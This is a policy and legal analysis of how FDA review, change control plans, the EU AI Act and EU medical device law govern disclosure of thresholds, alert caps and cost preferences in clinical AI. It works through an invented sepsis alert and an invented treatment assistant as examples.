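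The same lawyers doubt whether the FDA has given safety enough weight. They agree that the agency was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Under the exemption, the vendor describes its own validation and no regulator reads the description. The new policy on single answers also lets the vendor judge whether a second option would be appropriate, and a vendor that prefers one treatment has an incentive to decide that no other is appropriate.

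Provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Their campaign concerns regulated devices, but the argument also counts against an exemption that relies on clinicians' own review. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pressed for firm limits on the FDA's reach, asking the agency not to use the word "device" for software outside the legal definition.

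Both sides were responding to a discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative functions are devices, and formal policy could be months or years away. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA's paper cites two studies that found generative AI too "opaque" to evaluate effectively under current device frameworks. If specialists with a full application struggle to evaluate a model, a clinician with a short explanation will not do better, but the clinician only has to check one recommendation for one patient. That is feasible when the recommendation follows a guideline, and much harder when two drugs are both acceptable and the choice depends on an unseen instruction.

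## FDA review of AI devices and their planned changes

The sepsis alert is a medical device according to the FDA's examples, and a treatment assistant that shows only one of two suitable drugs probably is too. The vendor must give the FDA evidence that either product is safe and effective before selling it. That submission may contain the answers to most of a hospital's questions about the alert's settings. The label gives the hospital much less of this information, and the public summary on the FDA's website includes even less.

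If no similar device exists for a 510(k) comparison, a vendor can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device type and set rules for it. The FDA authorised Prenosis's sepsis prediction tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, this way in April 2024. The sepsis alert's vendor could therefore probably file a 510(k) comparing its alert with that tool.

### Binding rules and a long-delayed draft

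In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what makers of AI devices should submit. By early December 2026 it had not finalised, revised or withdrawn the draft. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents for fiscal 2026, but it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

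A final version would still not be binding. But FDA reviewers can ask for anything they need to judge a submission, so a maker that leaves out a recommended item risks questions and delay. A hospital that finds a recommended item missing from the label cannot apply the same pressure. It can complain only that the vendor did not follow a suggestion.

| Subject | Required by regulation | Recommended in the draft |
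|---|---|---|
| Submission | The proposed labelling, in enough detail for the FDA to judge it | How the maker chose thresholds, what post-processing it applies, how it trained and tested the model |
| Label | Directions that let a clinician use the device safely and for its purpose | That the device uses AI, what data the maker used, how well it works in different groups, its known limits |
| Public summary of a 510(k) | Enough detail to show why the FDA found the device equivalent to an older one | The type of model, the data sets, plans for updates, and perhaps a model card |
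| Identification | For most devices, a unique identifier on the label, and a new one for each new version | Nothing further |

The FDA can also write binding rules, called special controls, for a single type of device. On November 30, 2026, it added such controls to the regulations for two types of analysis software, one of which examines images from swallowed capsule cameras, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Both classifications dated from December 2023, so the FDA took almost three years to codify them. Special controls can include labelling requirements, so the FDA could use them to make sepsis software state its alert threshold, and every later product of that type would have to comply.

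In January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

### What the FDA learns about the sepsis alert

The draft calls for far more disclosure than the source attributes did. The maker's description should be detailed enough for a competent AI specialist to build an equivalent model. It should explain "how any thresholds (e.g., operating points) were determined" and describe any post-processing, which would cover the sepsis alert's group adjustment and its cap. It should also describe the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, which would show the FDA whether the vendor counted each septic patient ten times.

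A vendor can explain how it chose a threshold without addressing the value judgment behind it. Statisticians often choose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag). If 6% of patients have sepsis and the scores are accurate, this method sets the threshold at 6%, which implies that a miss is nearly 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The vendor could satisfy the FDA by naming the method, without ever asking nurses or patients whether that ratio is about right.

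The label should contain less:

| Setting | File for the FDA | Label | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% threshold | The threshold and how the vendor chose it | Performance at that threshold | A general account of the model and its data |
| 4% threshold for one group | A description of the adjustment, with test results by group | Performance in important groups | The demographic make-up of the data |
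| Cap of twenty alerts | A description of the cap and its risks | The cap, as a known limitation | Perhaps nothing, because the cap limits the device and not the model |

These entries assume that the vendor follows the draft. The threshold is missing from the label column because the draft concentrates on settings that users can change. If hospitals could adjust the sepsis alert, the vendor should explain on the label when to choose a different setting and how a nurse can see which one is active. Because the vendor has fixed the threshold at 6%, it could report only how the product performs, and hospitals would get less information about the threshold than if they could change it.

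The draft is stronger on testing. It says the maker should show that the device works "as utilized by users", which is a good reason to test the alert with its cap on. The maker should also consider how well clinicians and the software perform together, instead of testing the model alone. A nurse ignoring the fifteenth alert of the day affects that combined performance without changing the model's AUROC.

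Unlike ONC, which set no minimum standard, the FDA can refuse a product. The draft says that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it, so a reviewer could demand that the vendor replace the cap with something safer. Hospitals benefit from this review even if they never read the file. But several thresholds might be safe enough to authorise, and the FDA does not choose among them for a particular ward.

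### The model card and the public summary

The FDA suggests a model card as an optional way to organise the label or the public summary. Its template covers intended use, performance, known biases, gaps in the data, risks and plans for updates. The draft also includes a complete public summary for an invented product that reads heart tracings to screen for "Disease X".

The most useful part for a buyer is a short calculation for 1,000 hypothetical patients, 200 of whom have Disease X. The software correctly flags 168 of the 200 and wrongly flags 136 healthy patients, or about 0.8 false positives for each case it finds. A reader can work out that it misses the other 32 cases. With the same figures for the sepsis alert, a hospital could decide for itself whether the alert found enough cases to justify its false alarms.

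The example also gives the study's targets. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, the software had to catch at least 75% of cases, and at least half of its positive results had to be correct. These targets are value judgments as well. A product could miss almost a quarter of patients with the disease and still succeed, and the example doesn't explain why that is acceptable.

Vendors can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary. A vendor filing a 510(k) can also avoid publishing a summary by submitting a statement that promises to send its safety and effectiveness information, minus trade secrets and similar material, to anyone who asks within 30 days of the request. This might suit a hospital better, because the promise covers the submission itself and not just a short account of it. The vendor would still decide first what to redact, and it might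 well regard its method of choosing the threshold as confidential.

### What audits of the summaries found

Two studies published in 2025 checked what makers disclosed in these public documents. One of them, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, in npj Digital Medicine, scored 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

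*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Of the devices' summaries, 46.7% omitted the study design, 53.3% omitted the training sample size, and 95.5% gave no demographic information. Only six devices had data from randomised trials.

These results show how little an outsider could have checked. The FDA may still have seen the missing evidence, since an item left out of the summary may be in the confidential file or on the label. Both samples predate any effect of the 2025 draft, and many of the devices are radiology tools, some simple enough to need less evidence than a sepsis alert. Still, a summary with three or four of the 17 items is unlikely to help a hospital find out about a cap on alerts.

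### How a change control plan works

Makers must generally file a new submission when they significantly modify an authorised device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The maker initially decides whether a change is significant enough to require one. If it concludes that a 510(k) device needs no new submission, it records its reasons in its own files and proceeds with the change.

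Congress created another route in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker describes future changes in a submission, and if the FDA authorises this change control plan, the maker can later make those changes without filing again. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker cannot get it authorised by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older product it was compared with.

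Section 515C allows the FDA to require that a plan include labelling for the device as it changes, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended. The statute uses the word "may", so the FDA can choose not to require them. Congress did not give hospitals a general right to be told about each change.

The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises the three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the sepsis alert, they might look like this:

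| Part of the plan | What it should contain | An invented plan for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that the maker can test, and whether they apply at every hospital | The main threshold may move between 5% and 8%, and the cap between 15 and 25 alerts, at all hospitals together |
| Modification protocol | Data, any retraining, tests, pass marks, and the way the maker releases updates and informs users | On recent records, the alert must catch at least 80% of septic patients, with no more than five false alarms for each one |
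| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | A higher threshold misses more patients but saves nurses' time and leaves more room under the cap |

"Improve performance" would be too vague for the first part of the plan, because neither the vendor nor the FDA could tell which changes it allowed. The FDA may also negotiate, and RAPS (2024) notes that a plan might need revisions before the agency can accept it. After authorisation, a vendor that wants a wider range or an easier test will generally have to file again.

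The guidance recommends that the label state that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may affect how it performs. After a change, the maker should revise the label to describe it. The public summary should outline the planned changes, the tests and how the maker will tell users about updates. The full protocol and test results can stay unpublished.

### Retuning the sepsis alert

Suppose the FDA clears the sepsis alert with the invented plan above. Six months later, nurses at several hospitals complain about false alarms, and the vendor considers raising the main threshold from 6% to 7%. It tests both settings on recent records, with these invented results per 1,000 patients:

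| | Threshold 6% | Threshold 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 43 (86%) | 41 (82%) |
| False alarms | 215 | 185 |
| False alarms per patient caught | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Implied ratio of harms, miss to false alarm | nearly 16:1 | about 13:1 |

The new threshold passes both tests and is within the authorised range, so the vendor can introduce it without asking the FDA. For every thousand patients, two more will go without an alert and nurses will deal with 30 fewer false alarms. A ward short of nurses may welcome the change and another might have preferred the old setting, but under the plan the vendor decides for both.

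| When | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The FDA | The full plan, including ranges, tests and pass marks |
| After clearance | The public | An outline of the planned changes, if the vendor follows the guidance |
| Purchase | The hospital | That the product has a plan and may change |
| Decision and testing | Nobody outside the vendor | The vendor keeps the results in its quality records |
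| Release | The hospital | A revised label or release note, in the form the plan promised |
| Later | The FDA | The test results, if an inspector asks for them |

Makers of high-risk devices with premarket approval send the FDA periodic reports that include changes to the device, but there is no such routine report for a 510(k) device like the sepsis alert.

The hospital is most vulnerable when the vendor releases the update. The vendor could truthfully describe the change as "alert settings optimised to reduce false alarms", and a busy IT department might install it without showing the note to the sepsis team. Nurses would notice fewer alerts and could reasonably conclude that fewer patients were sick. A useful note would give the old and new thresholds and the two extra misses. Whether the vendor has to write one depends largely on the update procedure in its plan, so the wording of that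 procedure matters more to a hospital than most of the technical protocol. A new device identifier might alert the hospital, but the vendor could argue that a different threshold within the authorised range does not make a new version.

Changes to post-processing can also affect one another. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts during the day, so a ward reaches its cap less often, and some patients who would have had no alert late in the evening might now get one. The vendor will miss this effect if it tests the threshold without the cap. If it lowered the threshold to 5% to catch more patients and left the cap at twenty, the ward could reach the cap sooner and some patients could miss alerts late in the evening.

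The plan covers only the main threshold and the cap, so giving a second group of patients its own lower threshold would be outside it. The vendor would then have to decide whether the change was significant enough to require a new submission. A change that greatly altered who received alerts probably would be, but the hospital would again depend on the vendor's judgment unless the FDA stepped in.

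There is a good case for these plans despite their gaps. Without one, a vendor may leave a bad threshold in place for months because filing again is slow, or call the change minor and record it privately. With a plan, the FDA at least sees the limits and tests in advance. The effect on choices that involve value judgments is more mixed, because the FDA approves a range of acceptable trade-offs and the vendor can then move within that range as often as it likes.

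### Generative devices

The FDA has been collecting advice on generative AI devices since 2024. MedTech Dive and Covington report that its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met that November to discuss managing these devices throughout their life, and met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. The FDA then released its discussion paper in August 2026. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and that it does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

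More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS published *GenAI*. Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Congress may also act, since a senator has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

UpDoc's announcement of a clearance and HHS's later denial make it hard to say whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a language model. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". UpDoc and HHS could both be right if fixed rules made the medical decisions and the language model only handled the conversation. A hospital would have to find out which parts of the product the FDA had reviewed.

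Some products may reach patients without that review. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes the government as letting medical AI reach patients before its makers prove it is safe. This is a secondary account that gives little detail, but if it is right, a hospital could be using a generative device that has no public summary.

The discussion paper would sort products by how strongly they direct or take action and by how bad the results of a wrong answer could be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity, from giving information to acting with full autonomy. The treatment assistant directs action when it names a single drug. Its makers would test it first on standard cases and then in conditions closer to practice, for example by running it silently alongside real care, having clinicians judge its answers, or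 conducting a prospective study. The FDA compares this to the way doctors train, pass exams and work under supervision.

Comparing the assistant's answers with clinicians' judgments is the most likely of these tests to expose a preference for cheaper drugs. In the diabetes case, a panel might split between the sulfonylurea and the SGLT2 inhibitor while the assistant always picked the sulfonylurea. But if the maker asked the panel only whether each answer was acceptable, the assistant could get a perfect score.

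The 2025 draft has a similar gap. It describes AI bias as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way". A sulfonylurea is not an incorrect answer for this patient, so a vendor could truthfully report no known bias of this kind. The FDA reviews whether a product is safe and effective and does not normally ask who pays less. It would be more likely to notice the cost instruction if a study showed the extra episodes of low blood sugar.

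### When the model belongs to another company

Under the draft, the maker of a device that contains a pre-trained model should state which data went into the model and how the maker obtained the model. The treatment assistant's vendor may be unable to identify the data. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that models from outside companies can affect what a device refuses to discuss and how its makers control versions, yet device makers may have little access to information about those models.

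The FDA's discussion paper suggests letting the model's developer send that information directly to the agency in a voluntary master file. The file could cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data and the developer's promises about updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission. The FDA's acceptance of the file would not authorise the model, and the device maker would still have to show that the finished product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

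A master file would help the FDA but do little for the hospital, because the developer could give the FDA information that the vendor never learned and so could not put on a label. Large AI companies may be unwilling to take part without this arrangement.

The FDA has not decided how change control plans should work for generative devices. Lenz thinks they could help but points to a gap that comes earlier: the discussion paper offers no method for setting the requirements on which a maker would base its pass marks, even though the outputs vary and the model may keep changing. A plan depends on those pass marks. For the treatment assistant, some changes look much easier to describe than others:

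| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the cost instruction in the system prompt | Yes, if the plan limits the change and tests its effect on recommendations |
| Adding new guidelines to the library | Yes, for named types of source |
| Further post-training on new ratings | Partly, because the effects could reach questions that nobody tested |
| A planned move to a newer base model | Perhaps, if the vendor can keep the old one until testing ends |
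| An unannounced change by the base model's developer | No, because the vendor cannot test it before patients are affected |

For the reworded cost instruction, the vendor could run 300 close cases before and after the change and promise that the share of answers recommending the cheaper drug would not rise by more than five percentage points. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 300, or about 2.8 points, so 19 tests in 20 would give a figure within about 5.5 points of the truth. That is too imprecise to enforce a five-point limit reliably, although using the same cases both times would reduce the noise. Several thousand cases would be better. A language model can answer them cheaply, but paying doctors to confirm that the evidence in each case is close would be expensive.

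Even a large test can miss changes it wasn't designed to measure. A new base model might keep the same balance between the two diabetes drugs but start refusing to discuss insulin doses. The vendor can add tests for refusals, dangerous doses and missing warnings, but no list of tests can cover everything a product might do if it answers any question. Narrowing the product would help, because an assistant that handled only type 2 diabetes and chose from a fixed set of drugs would have far fewer possible answers. Its vendor could then write a plan almost as specific as the one for the sepsis alert.

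Unannounced changes need a different remedy. The FDA has asked how device makers can detect and respond to updates to a model they do not own, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own. A vendor could repeat its test cases every night and switch the assistant off if the answers changed. Using a version that the developer cannot alter would be better, but few of the models that Flathers and colleagues tested had one. If the developer retired that version, the vendor would have to move to a new one on the developer's schedule, even if its plan or the FDA was not ready.

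## EU rules for AI in medical devices

A hospital in the European Union that buys the sepsis alert in December 2026 has a right to the information that medical device law requires. The AI Act's additional disclosure duties for high-risk systems do not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028, and lawmakers may remove most of them before then.

### What lawmakers decided in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk duties. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and it became law on July 27, 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in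 products such as medical devices.

Lawmakers cited missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A vendor that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the AI Act, so much of what vendors do in practice will depend on the standards. The European Parliament's timeline shows that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

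Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, which includes medical devices, alongside each product's own law. Almost none of these requirements apply directly to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but lawmakers expect similar ones to be added to those products' own laws later.

On March 26, 2026, Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported, but the final omnibus moved only machinery. The European Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate revision of device law in December 2025, and that proposal is still pending. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry group, urged lawmakers to support it. Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on December 3, 2026, and largely kept the Commission's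 text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept the move. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree on a final text.

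| Rule | If devices stay in Section A | If devices move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, Article 6(1) | Applies from August 2028 | Applies from August 2028 |
| Technical documentation, Article 11 and Annex IV | Applies from August 2028 | Does not apply directly |
| Instructions for use, Article 13 | Applies from August 2028 | Does not apply directly |
| Device law's own file and instructions | Applies now | Still applies |

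Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk* objected that under the March amendments, medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose the safeguards that give the label meaning. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* replied on behalf of device makers that device law would still provide oversight. For example, it said, makers of software that helps pathologists detect cancer must already demonstrate its clinical validity and monitor its safety after sale.

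Someone would still check whether such software works, as MedTech Europe says, but device law does not expressly require a vendor to record what its software optimises for or to tell hospitals in advance which changes it plans. Hospitals would lose the benefit of these AI Act requirements unless the Commission wrote them into device law. The omnibus requires the Commission to do this for machinery by August 2028, and a similar instruction for medical devices would answer much of the criticism.

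Keeping medical devices in Section A would not guarantee that these duties apply either. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where vendors can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because the law covering their product protects people at least as well. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council called this an effective way to deal with overlaps. Articles 11 and 13 are in that range, so the Commission could decide that a device's existing instructions are good enough.

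### Products that arrive before the deadline

The omnibus also exempts products already on the market from the high-risk duties, provided their design does not change significantly. For example, if the sepsis alert's vendor lawfully sells its first copy in the EU in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model to new hospitals for years without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, which may cover products sold to public hospitals.

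Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and then change their products as little as possible. It is unclear whether moving an alert threshold from 6% to 7% would count as a significant change. A private hospital that buys the alert in 2031 might still receive instructions written only to satisfy device law, so its purchasing team should ask when the model first went on sale.

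The AI Act already requires vendors of systems that generate text, including the treatment assistant, to mark that text as AI-generated in a form that other software can detect. Vendors with products on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. A hospital can use the mark to identify AI-generated advice, but not to learn why the advice favours one drug.

### What device law requires in the meantime

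The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices, including software. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A treatment assistant that lists two diabetes drugs and explains that it puts the cheaper one first because of cost may be exempt from FDA regulation but would still be a device in the EU.

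The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or above. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The sepsis alert would be in class IIb or III. A missed case can kill, which points to class III, but the vendor might argue for IIb because nurses also watch for sepsis. The treatment assistant would be at least class IIa, and perhaps IIb, since dangerously low blood sugar can put a patient in hospital.

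A notified body must assess the vendor's work before a device in class IIa or higher can be sold. Notified bodies are independent organisations, usually companies, that a national authority has approved and that the vendor pays. TÜV companies do this work, so their association has a commercial interest in keeping independent checks, though it also has a point about safety. If the assessment succeeds, the vendor can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. Some software still on sale has not been assessed this way, because older rules let many makers certify their own software, and certain products can stay on the market under those rules until the end of 2028.

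The instructions that come with a device must cover its intended purpose, patients and users, expected clinical benefits, performance, and any remaining risks and limits. A vendor with a website must also publish the safety and performance information there and keep it up to date. Article 7 bans instructions and advertising that mislead users, including by failing to mention a likely risk.

These rules already give a hospital a good claim to know that the sepsis alert is capped at twenty alerts a day, because a patient who deteriorates after the twentieth faces a likely risk even when the product is used exactly as the vendor intended. The hospital's claim to know the 6% threshold is weaker, because the vendor can report performance without stating the threshold, as on an FDA label.

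The treatment assistant's vendor could describe performance and side effects but leave out cost, since a saving is not a clinical benefit. However, a regulator could call the vendor's advertising misleading if it promised the best treatment according to current evidence while the vendor used the system prompt to instruct the model to consider price.

### How a clinical product becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a medical AI product is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The AI Act thus relies on the classes in device law. But the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the two laws interact, states that a high-risk label under the AI Act does not in turn raise a product's class under device law.

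The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance where safety is not involved. A vendor could not exempt the treatment assistant by calling it "user assistance", because the assistant is itself a device, not a component of one. Even if it were a component, it would still be covered if its failure would endanger health.

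Annex III provides a second route. It includes AI that sorts emergency calls, prioritizes ambulance dispatch, or triages emergency patients, whether or not the product is a medical device.

| Product | Why it is or is not high-risk | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert on hospital wards | Device in class IIb or III | Notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| Treatment assistant | Device in class IIa or above | Notified body | August 2, 2028 |
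| Device that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first | Device and Annex III use | Whoever device law requires | Probably December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency call sorter that is not a device | Annex III use | The vendor itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Appointment scheduler | Normally neither | No one | None |

The third row is uncertain because the omnibus specifies how to assess a product that fits both routes but does not clearly state which date applies. A sepsis vendor could end up in that row by selling a version that ranks patients in an emergency waiting room, because the intended purpose would differ even if the model were identical.

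### The technical documentation

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the vendor to write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system and to keep it current. The documentation is for the notified body and the national authorities. A device maker can combine it with the file it already keeps under device law. Small and mid-sized vendors may use a simplified form, which could shorten the explanations, but the Commission has not yet produced it.

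Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, and its second point comes closer than the source attributes did to requiring disclosure of value-laden choices. The vendor must describe the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, its assumptions about the people hospitals will use the system on, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The documentation must also cover how the vendor labelled its data and tested the system, and any pre-trained model from another company that it used or modified.

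Annex IV would require the vendor to record the sepsis alert's 6% threshold and the reason for choosing it, because the threshold is a key design choice. It would also cover the lower threshold for one group, because that threshold assumes the model underestimates those patients' risk.

It also fits the treatment assistant well. Post-training literally optimises a model for its raters' rewards, and the instructions to raters are part of how the vendor labelled its data. The system prompt's instruction to prefer cheaper drugs is a design choice in the ordinary sense.

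The Act's requirement to record trade-offs covers only those in the technical solutions that a vendor adopted to comply with the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Trading missed cases against false alarms arguably falls under accuracy, but trading a patient's risk of low blood sugar against an insurer's drug bill does not clearly fall under any of these requirements. The vendor would therefore have to disclose it as a design choice or as something the system optimises for.

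As with the FDA, a vendor's explanation might also pass if it names a standard statistical method but leaves out the ratio of harms, since an assessor checking safety and completeness has no particular reason to ask about the ratio.

### The instructions for use

Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what the vendor must tell the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The instructions for use must include the product's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could lead to risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. "When appropriate", they must also include the product's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. "Where applicable", they must include information to help the hospital interpret the output.

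Nothing in this list corresponds to the reasons for design choices or to what the system optimises for.

| Choice | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor identified past sepsis cases | The labelling method | Perhaps a general account of the data |
| 6% threshold | The value and the reason for it | Performance at that setting; the value itself is arguable |
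| 4% threshold for one group | The adjustment, the assumption behind it and tests for bias | Performance in that group, when appropriate |
| Cap of twenty alerts | The cap and its risks | The cap, as a known circumstance that creates a risk |
| Raters' instruction to reward cheaper drugs | The instruction, or a description of it | Nothing specific |
| Cost sentence in the system prompt | The preference, as a design choice | Arguable, as information needed to interpret the ranking |
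| Filter that deletes the second-best drug | How the filter changes the output | Should appear as a limitation |

A vendor could therefore follow Article 13 closely and give a hospital a clear, accurate document that doesn't explain why it chose 6%. The vendor would probably have the reason on file, and the notified body might have read it, but the hospital would have to ask for it.

### Whether Article 13 could reach the threshold

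A hospital's lawyer could argue for a broader reading of Article 13, which begins with a general requirement that a system be transparent enough for hospitals to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The sepsis alert's output is an alarm, which a nurse cannot interpret without knowing roughly what level of risk sets it off. If the scores are accurate, a patient just over the 6% threshold has about a 6% chance of having sepsis, so a nurse who takes the alarm to mean that sepsis is likely has misread it.

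The same argument applies to the lower threshold and the cap. An alarm means a risk of at least 6% for most patients, but at least 4% for one group. Silence means that a patient's score is below the threshold only until the ward reaches the cap. A nurse who doesn't know about the cap will still find silence reassuring after that point, when it no longer gives any information about the patient's score.

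This reading seems sound for the settings themselves, but it does not cover the vendor's reasons for choosing them. A nurse can interpret a 6% alarm correctly without knowing how the vendor weighed missed cases against false alarms.

To reach that conclusion, the lawyer would have to rely on the word "appropriately" and on Recital 72, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's aims. It describes the instructions as helping hospitals choose the right system as well as operate it. Hospital staff cannot judge whether the sepsis alert suits a ward with few nurses without knowing how many false alarms the vendor was willing to accept per miss. The vendor would answer that recitals create no duties of their own, and that lawmakers who wanted hospitals to see the rationale could have required it in Article 13, as they did in Annex IV. The vendor probably has the stronger argument,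 but winning it would matter less than it appears to, because a hospital that knows the threshold can work out the implied ratio of harms for itself.

The broad reading is more useful for the treatment assistant, because the assistant gives no number that would reveal the preference. A clinician who sees the sulfonylurea listed first will naturally assume it is the better drug for the patient. If price decided the order, the clinician has misread the output, and the instructions should have prevented that. One sentence would be enough: "When the evidence for two treatments is similar, the assistant lists the cheaper one first." The hospital would still need to ask whose costs the vendor meant and what counted as similar.

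Courts have had no reason to rule on this because Article 13 does not yet apply. The Commission must publish guidelines on it, and a future technical standard could be more specific. A standard that required vendors to state every fixed threshold would settle the question for the sepsis alert. Once the duty applies, a vendor that leaves out required information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies). A hospital can also complain to the national authority, which, unlike the hospital, can demand the documentation.

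### What confidentiality does to the file

Article 78 prevents the hospital from getting the file from regulators or the notified body instead. It requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, especially trade secrets and source code. If a hospital asked the notified body why the sepsis alert's threshold was 6%, it would normally have to refuse to answer. The article has applied since August 2025, before most of the duties that will produce the information take effect.

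Article 78's duty of confidentiality binds only those who receive the information. A vendor may still show a hospital all or part of its own file, and a hospital can make this a condition of buying. The article also doesn't excuse a vendor from providing anything that Article 13 requires. If a hospital needs to know the threshold to interpret an alarm, the vendor can't withhold it on the grounds that an assessor would have to keep it secret.

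The omnibus also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, ask the national authority for documentation they need for their work. An equality body could use this to find out why one group of patients has a 4% threshold. It would have to follow the same confidentiality rules, so a hospital might learn that the body had objected to the adjustment but not see the evidence.

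### Changes that the vendor plans in advance

The AI Act has its own version of the FDA's change control plans. If a vendor describes future changes in its technical documentation and the assessor accepts them, making those changes does not normally require a new assessment. The Act explicitly provides for this in systems that keep learning after sale. The same should hold for a threshold that staff adjust by hand, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the vendor planned in the first assessment. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidance also addresses such changes.

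Article 13 requires the instructions to include changes that the vendor has planned and their effect on performance. This tells hospitals more than they would learn under the FDA's guidance, which leaves much of the detail to a file that they do not see. Suppose the sepsis alert's vendor planned to move the main threshold anywhere between 5% and 8%. It would be hard to describe that change clearly without giving the range. A hospital could then work out that the vendor might treat a miss as anywhere from 11.5 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

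Oddly, this means a vendor must tell the hospital about its threshold if it plans to adjust it, but may be able to withhold the 6% figure if it never intends to change it.

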